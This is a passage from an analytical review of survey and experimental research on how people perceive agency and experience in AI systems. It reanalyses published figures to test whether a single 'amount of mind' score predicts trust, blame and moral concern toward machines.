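Fifteen of its questions concern mental capacities, with five each about animals, technology and nature. Each set of five covers intentions, free will, consciousness, emotions and having a mind of its own. For example, one question asks how far a cheetah experiences emotions, and another how far a robot has consciousness. Another 15 questions ask about qualities such as being durable, useful or good-looking. Researchers can use these to check whether someone with a high score simply gives high ratings to everything.

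The 15 mental questions only loosely measure a single general tendency. Answers about animals tend to group together, and answers about technology and nature tend to form a second group. The two groups are related closely enough for researchers to add them into one score, but a person can readily see minds in animals without seeing any in cars or mountains. HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) reports that the developers tested the scale's factor structure and reliability, but did not list the ten questions they dropped from the original 40. If those ten fitted the general tendency poorly, dropping them would have made it look more coherent than it was.

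Even if this questionnaire revealed a perfectly general tendency, that would not show that agency and experience are one dimension. Only one of its five capacities, emotions, clearly belongs to experience, so it has just three questions about feeling, each about a different kind of entity. Its total score mainly shows whether people who see minds in one kind of entity also see them in another.

The tendency could still produce a correlation when many people rate the same entity. Someone inclined to see minds in machines might credit ChatGPT with both more intelligence and more feeling, which may account for part of the 0.42 correlation between the two in the survey by Colombatto and colleagues. If the tendency raises the ratings of all entities equally, averaging removes its effect from comparisons between entities, just as it removes the effect of a preference for high numbers. If it raises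 ratings of robots more than ratings of people, it changes where the average robot falls on the scale, but there is no obvious reason why it would make one robot's agency and experience match.

### What AI systems can separate

Among animals, a human-like body, complex behavior and being alive usually go together. An AI system can have one of these without the others. A chatbot, for example, converses and solves problems, but it is not alive and has no body.

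| If people relied only on | A capable chatbot should get | What surveys found |
|---|---|---|
| The usual link between thinking and feeling | High agency, so high experience too | Experience far below what agency would predict |
| Overall similarity to humans | Similar positions on both scales | Moderate agency, very low experience |
| Being alive | Low ratings on everything | More agency than a rock or a plate |
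| Habits of using numbers | No particular average | A modest correlation between individuals' ratings |

Aliveness is the worst of the explanations here at accounting for all perceived mind, but learned association and similarity also need amending. Learned association works only if people have learned that machines are an exception. This is easy to believe, since calculators and chess programs outperformed people at specific tasks long before ChatGPT. Similarity works only if its parts are considered separately, so that similar speech raises perceived thinking while a dissimilar body lowers perceived feeling.

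Research on robots supports splitting human-like appearance into separate features. A talk abstract on Robohub describes a study of 24 robots in which body parts (such as arms and legs), facial features and surface details (such as skin) separately predicted the emotional, social-moral and physical capacities people inferred. Two robots could therefore look equally human overall and still seem to have different minds.

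Behavior may matter more than appearance. In *Beyond human-likeness*, researchers scanned the brains of 42 people as they played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm. Participants attributed more mind to the more human-like opponents, but how social an opponent seemed had more influence than how human-like it was. None of the three artificial opponents was alive, so aliveness can't explain the differences between them. However, the finding that socialness mattered more came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample and needs to be replicated.

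The Corion experiments favor learned association over overall similarity. When people had also read whether the assistant could feel, its autonomy had little effect on how sentient they thought it was. If they had been judging sentience by overall similarity to humans, autonomy should still have had a strong effect, because it made the assistant more human-like regardless of what they had read about its feelings. A preference for high numbers can't explain the results, because random assignment spreads that preference evenly across the groups.

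Learned association is therefore the best-supported explanation of why average ratings of thinking and feeling agree. Similarity to humans is the main rival, and may also be part of how people learn the association. Aliveness may limit which entities people credit with bodily feeling. Habits and general tendencies might still explain why some people rate the same entity higher than others do on both capacities. A survey could better separate learned association from similarity by asking people to rate animals, plants, chatbots and humanoid robots for thinking, feeling, aliveness, and similarity to humans in body and behavior. If thinking and feeling still correlated strongly among entities with matching ratings on the other three questions, similarity and aliveness would not be enough to explain the correlation.

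## What one dimension would predict about trust, blame and moral concern for machines

The number of dimensions has practical consequences if people rely on perceived mind when they decide whether to follow a machine's advice, blame it for an accident or object to someone damaging it. If they place every entity on one scale and judge it by its position there, three predictions follow:

1. A machine that seems more capable will also seem more able to feel.
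2. Blame and moral concern will rise together, since both increase with the amount of mind people see.
3. A single "how much mind" score will predict people's judgments as well as separate scores for agency and experience.

The predictions cover only the part of a judgment that depends on perceived mind, so moral concern for a river, for example, isn't evidence against them.

### Do more capable machines seem more able to feel?

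The first prediction fails if taken strictly, because in ratings from Ladak and colleagues, Cicero matched a toddler on agency but not on experience. ChatGPT and Siri scored clearly higher than a rock on agency but no higher on pain and pleasure.

The one-dimension view holds up better in a weaker form, in which people who see more ability in an AI also tend to see more feeling in it. Among people rating ChatGPT, scores for intelligence and experience correlated at 0.42. Banks and Li report a correlation of 0.475 between people's beliefs about the agency and the experience of AI in general. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, found a correlation of 0.50 among 180 people who rated AI systems in stories about moral violations. In these three samples, one score accounted for only 18 to 25 percent of the variance in the other.

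### Punishment and reluctance to harm

In the 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues asked two questions directly relevant to the second prediction. Respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, and which would be more painful to harm if the respondent were forced to harm one. Gray and colleagues correlated the answers with the characters' scores on the two rotated factors.

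| Judgment | Correlation with Agency | Correlation with Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving punishment | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Reluctance to harm | 0.26 | 0.85 |

These correlations suggest that blame and moral concern have almost separate foundations, but part of the contrast comes from the rotation, which makes the two factors uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any judgment with two uncorrelated scores can't add up to more than 1, so if punishment correlates with Agency at 0.82, its correlation with Experience can be at most 0.57.

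Plain averages of the agency and experience capacities would give different results, because the two averages correlate at about 0.89 across the 13 characters. A judgment that correlated at 0.82 with one average would have to correlate at 0.47 or more with the other. If the two averages lie equally far from the first unrotated component, punishment would correlate at roughly 0.8 with average agency and 0.6 with average experience, and reluctance to harm at roughly 0.65 and 0.85. The same answers would then look much more like the product of one general dimension, with punishment leaning toward agency and reluctance to harm toward experience.

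A single score for "amount of mind" would still miss a good deal of information about the moral judgments. When the 45-degree rotation is reversed, the first component, which represents this general score, correlates 0.74 with punishment and 0.78 with reluctance to harm, explaining 54 and 62 percent of their variance. The second component explains another 18 and 17 percentage points, although it accounted for only 8 percent of the variance in the capacity ratings. With 13 characters, a second score unrelated to either judgment would add about 4 points on average.

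The published figures also imply that the correlation between punishment and reluctance to harm is between about 0.16 and 0.64. The two therefore tend to rise together, consistent with the second prediction, but not perfectly.

The single scale predicts the other four judgments well, including liking a character and wanting to save it. All four correlated with both factors to a similar degree, so leaving out the second component reduces the explained variance by at most 6 percentage points.

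### Moral agency and moral patiency

A healthy adult is both a moral agent, who can do wrong, and a moral patient, who can be wronged. Most people would consider a newborn only a moral patient. Ladak and colleagues measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for an entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. They measured moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

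Ratings of moral agency (blame) and moral patiency (concern) diverged for machines. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car had the highest moral agency of the 14 AI systems, at 54.58 out of 100. This was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's score, but the car's moral patiency was well below an ant's. Again converting the researchers' verbal summaries to numbers gives a correlation between moral agency and moral patiency of about 0.55 for the 12 non-AI entities and 0.43 for all 26. The same rough method gave 0.84 and 0.77 for agency and experience. Blame and concern are therefore less closely related than the two kinds of perceived mind, partly because of entities such as the river.

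The researchers then used agency and experience ratings to predict the moral ratings. Each slope below is the expected rise in a moral rating when one mind rating goes up by a point and the other stays the same. The last two rows come from a single model of all 26 entities.

| | Moral agency: slope for agency | Moral agency: slope for experience | Moral patiency: slope for agency | Moral patiency: slope for experience |
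|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, modeled alone | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| AI systems, in the joint model | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Other entities, in the joint model | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

In the first row, agency and experience predict moral agency about equally, and experience predicts moral patiency more than twice as strongly as agency does. In the joint model, experience still predicts moral patiency about twice as strongly, but the slope for agency in predicting moral agency is now more than three times the slope for experience. For entities other than AI, experience is unrelated to moral agency once agency is controlled for, as Gray and colleagues' account would predict.

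A single score can predict moral concern almost as well as separate agency and experience scores, even if the two have unequal slopes. If agency and experience ratings of AI systems vary and correlate as the intelligence and experience ratings of ChatGPT did, a plain average of the two would keep about 94 percent of the variance in moral patiency that the separate scores explain. Both slopes are positive, so an entity with a higher average tends to get more moral concern.

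Neither approach predicts much. Perceived mind explained 11 percent of the variance in ratings of AI systems' moral agency and 18 percent in ratings of their moral patiency. People rated Cicero highest in agency, but they rated only Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero below it in moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people also consider how much damage a system could do, which would explain the car's high rating, and whether it has a physical body. The four systems rated highest in moral patiency, three robots and the car, all have one.

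### Blame after an AI causes harm

Joo's participants read about violations based on real incidents, such as photo software labeling Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received about 8 percent on average, but people who saw more mind in it assigned it a larger share.

If blame depended mainly on agency, as it did in 2007, agency should have been the better predictor. Instead, responsibility given to the AI correlated at 0.36 with agency and 0.39 with experience. From these figures and the correlation of 0.50 between agency and experience, we can work out that two separate scores would explain 18.8 percent of the differences between people, and one combined score also 18.8 percent. The third prediction could hardly do better. (Joo's own regression, which used every rating instead of each person's average,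 gave experience a much larger slope than agency, 4.09 compared with 0.97, so a single score may fit less well when the same person judges several systems.)

In two other experiments, Joo gave the AI a name and human details, such as a love of hiking or playing the guitar. Participants blamed the humanized AI more. In the second experiment, they assigned it 10 percent of the responsibility, compared with 6 percent for the plain version, though this difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. The details raised both perceived agency and perceived experience, so the experiments can't show which of the two mattered.

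Perceived mind was less strongly related to blame in Nguyen and colleagues' study of mock jurors. Just over a third of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system. The amount of fault they assigned it had rank correlations of 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, neither reliably different from zero. These results probably differ from Joo's because the jurors rated the AI systems they used every day, while Joo's participants rated the system they were blaming. Someone may think their own chatbot has no mind and still find fault with a fictional agent that deletes a company's files.

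When it is unclear who caused a failure, perceived agency can reduce the blame a machine receives. Kawai and colleagues designed their game to pay less than participants had been led to expect, then asked who was the cause and who was responsible. Participants who credited the robot with more agency were less likely to name it as the cause, perhaps because a clever robot seemed unlikely to have played badly. Those who credited it with more experience held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared for the computer. The 2007 question could not have revealed this effect, because it specified that both characters had caused a death.

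### Threat and moral treatment

The Corion experiments best test whether agency and experience have different consequences, because Pauketat and colleagues varied the descriptions instead of relying on differences between participants. After reading about Corion, people answered questions about AI in general. "Perceived harm" was the belief that AI may harm people, including future generations. "Moral treatment" covered views such as the belief that AIs deserve respect, and "scope of justice" covered whether fairness considerations apply to them.

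The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Those for Experiments 3 and 4 were calculated from the published F statistics. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Effect | One capacity described (Experiments 1 and 2) | Both described (Experiment 3) | Both described (Experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
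| Sentience on perceived harm | 0.32 | about 0* | under 0.1* |
| Autonomy on moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sentience on moral treatment | 0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Autonomy on scope of justice | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.18 |
| Sentience on scope of justice | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but sentience did so in only one of three, the one that gave no information about autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants in that experiment found a sentient Corion threatening because they assumed it was also autonomous. The results partly support this explanation. The sentience description raised perceived autonomy a little over half as much as the autonomy description did. If threat rose in proportion to perceived autonomy, we would expect sentience to raise it by about 0.16, half the observed effect. With about 250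 people per experiment, the rest could be due to chance.

The difference between autonomy and sentience is less certain than the counts of "three out of three" and "one out of three" suggest. Autonomy had a small effect on perceived harm in every experiment, and in the largest one the effect was only just significant (p = 0.043). Sentience had no significant effect in that experiment, but the difference between the two effects may have been due to chance. Only Experiment 3 shows a clear gap between them.

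Both descriptions, however, increased moral concern, and in Experiment 4 autonomy improved moral treatment almost as much as sentience did. People who thought Corion was both autonomous and sentient saw more mind in it than people who read about only one capacity, but they showed no reliably greater moral concern in that experiment, so one capacity was apparently enough. A single dimension could fit this result if concern levels off beyond a certain amount of mind.

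A single dimension is worse at predicting perceived threat. Pauketat and colleagues also gave participants a general mind scale, with questions about both feeling and thinking. In Experiment 3, describing the machine as sentient raised that score by about 2.5 standard deviations, and describing it as autonomous raised it by 0.8. If threat depended on the amount of perceived mind, the sentience description should have raised perceived threat about three times as much as the autonomy description, but only the autonomy description had an effect.

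### Taking a chatbot's advice

Trust provides the strongest case against a single score. Colombatto and colleagues asked people which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and let them change their own. When the two answers differed, people switched 58 percent of the time. Switching did little to improve their accuracy, because the supposed ChatGPT answers came from earlier participants and were correct about as often as their own (62 percent).

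People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while people who credited it with more experience took it less often. The published slopes, 0.31 for intelligence and −1.04 for experience, are not directly comparable because the regression includes an interaction between the two scores. The large standard error for experience indicates that its slope applies to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero. In a second analysis of individual choices, which appears to have used standardized scores, the slopes were nearly equal in size, at 0.44 and −0.45.

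These slopes are almost equal and opposite, so they would cancel out in an average of the two scores. A researcher who had measured only overall mind would have found practically no relationship with advice-taking, and might have concluded that it doesn't matter whether people see a mind in a chatbot.

Careless answers could explain part of the negative slope for experience. Most people rated ChatGPT's experience so low that someone who clicked at random and averaged about 50 would count as seeing an unusual amount of feeling in it. Such participants would contribute to the slope if they also ignored the advice more often. The researchers removed 82 people who failed attention questions, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. They also point out that feelings might matter more, and perhaps in the opposite direction, for advice about relationships or mental health.

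The result also depends on how researchers measure trust. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −0.10). A study that measured only stated trust would have supported the idea that more perceived mind means more trust.

### Two kinds of companionship

Banks and Li looked for a similar division in what people want from an AI companion, distinguishing feeling inspired or improved by it from feeling in tune with it. In their analysis, beliefs about agency were linked to the first and beliefs about experience to the second. They interpret these links as two separate routes to companionship.

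Their figures also fit a simpler account. Ratings of the two kinds of companionship, feeling improved and feeling in tune, correlated at 0.78, and the researchers entered both together to predict each belief about mind. This isolates what is unique to each kind and leaves out what they share. Correlations calculated from the published coefficients are about 0.66 between experience and feeling improved and 0.73 between experience and feeling in tune, compared with about 0.56 and 0.43 for agency. Experience was therefore the better predictor of both kinds, including the one that the researchers connect with agency. The analysis used only 38 people, so none of these differences is secure.

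### When one score is enough

How much a researcher loses by averaging two scores can be worked out exactly. If agency and experience are standardized and correlate at r, and their standardized slopes for some outcome are b₁ and b₂, an equal average explains less of the outcome's variance than the two separate scores by

(1 − r)(b₁ − b₂)² / 2.

Averaging the agency and experience scores loses little explained variance if the two are closely correlated or have similar slopes. The loss is largest when the slopes have opposite signs. If the scores correlate at r = 0.42 and have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, averaging reduces explained variance by about 1 percentage point. With slopes of 0.3 and −0.3, it loses 10 points, which is all the variance the two scores could explain.

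The next table applies this to the studies that report enough figures. For the 2007 survey, the single score is the first unrotated component.

| Outcome | Explained by two scores | Explained by one score |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving punishment (Gray and colleagues) | 72% | 54% |
| Reluctance to harm (Gray and colleagues) | 79% | 62% |
| Responsibility given to the AI (Joo) | 19% | 19% |
| Feeling improved by a companion (Banks and Li) | 51% | 50% |
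| Feeling in tune with a companion (Banks and Li) | 54% | 46% |

The third prediction is therefore right for some judgments and badly wrong for others. Researchers can't use the first-component share to tell which judgments it gets right, because that share depends only on how the capacities correlate, not on how people use them to make judgments. Tzelios and colleagues sensibly argue that researchers should examine the structure of mind perception before applying it to policy or practice. But they reported no ratings of trust, blame or moral concern, so their single dimension still has to be tested against these.

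A single score is reasonable for ranking very different entities, such as rocks, dogs and people, or for predicting how much people value them. It is riskier for comparing machines with one another. In the ratings by Ladak and colleagues, averaging agency and experience would give the robot puppy Jennie a score of about 19 and Cicero at least 22, with Cicero's lead due entirely to its higher agency. Yet people showed clearly more moral concern for Jennie.

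The simplest check before averaging agency and experience scores is to standardize them and predict the outcome from both their sum and their difference. If the difference doesn't improve the prediction, the sum is enough for that outcome. This check needs a reasonably large sample, because a small study can easily miss a real effect of the difference.

Researchers should also look at how many people chose the lowest rating. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 66 percent of participants gave AI a zero on both experience questions, so their average of agency and experience is half their agency score. A combined "mind" score would then reflect only agency for most of the sample, but both agency and experience for the minority who thought that AI could feel something.

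Unreliable questions can make two scores look more distinct than they are. The two agency questions in that study had a reliability of 0.60, compared with 0.92 for experience. If agency and experience were a single dimension, the scores would be expected to correlate at √(0.60 × 0.92), or 0.74, at most, and a researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly reject the single dimension.

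Finally, the choice of questions determines what an overall score measures. Pauketat and colleagues' general mind scale included questions about both thinking and feeling, but it correlated with perceived sentience at between 0.84 and 0.89 in all four experiments, so in practice it was close to a sentience scale. HRI Scale Database found no final set of items for the one-dimensional measure from the 2022 studies, and only the first of those studies included questions about perceiving the surroundings and being aware of time. A self-driving car has cameras and a clock, so it would probably score considerably higher on that study's questions than on those of the other three.
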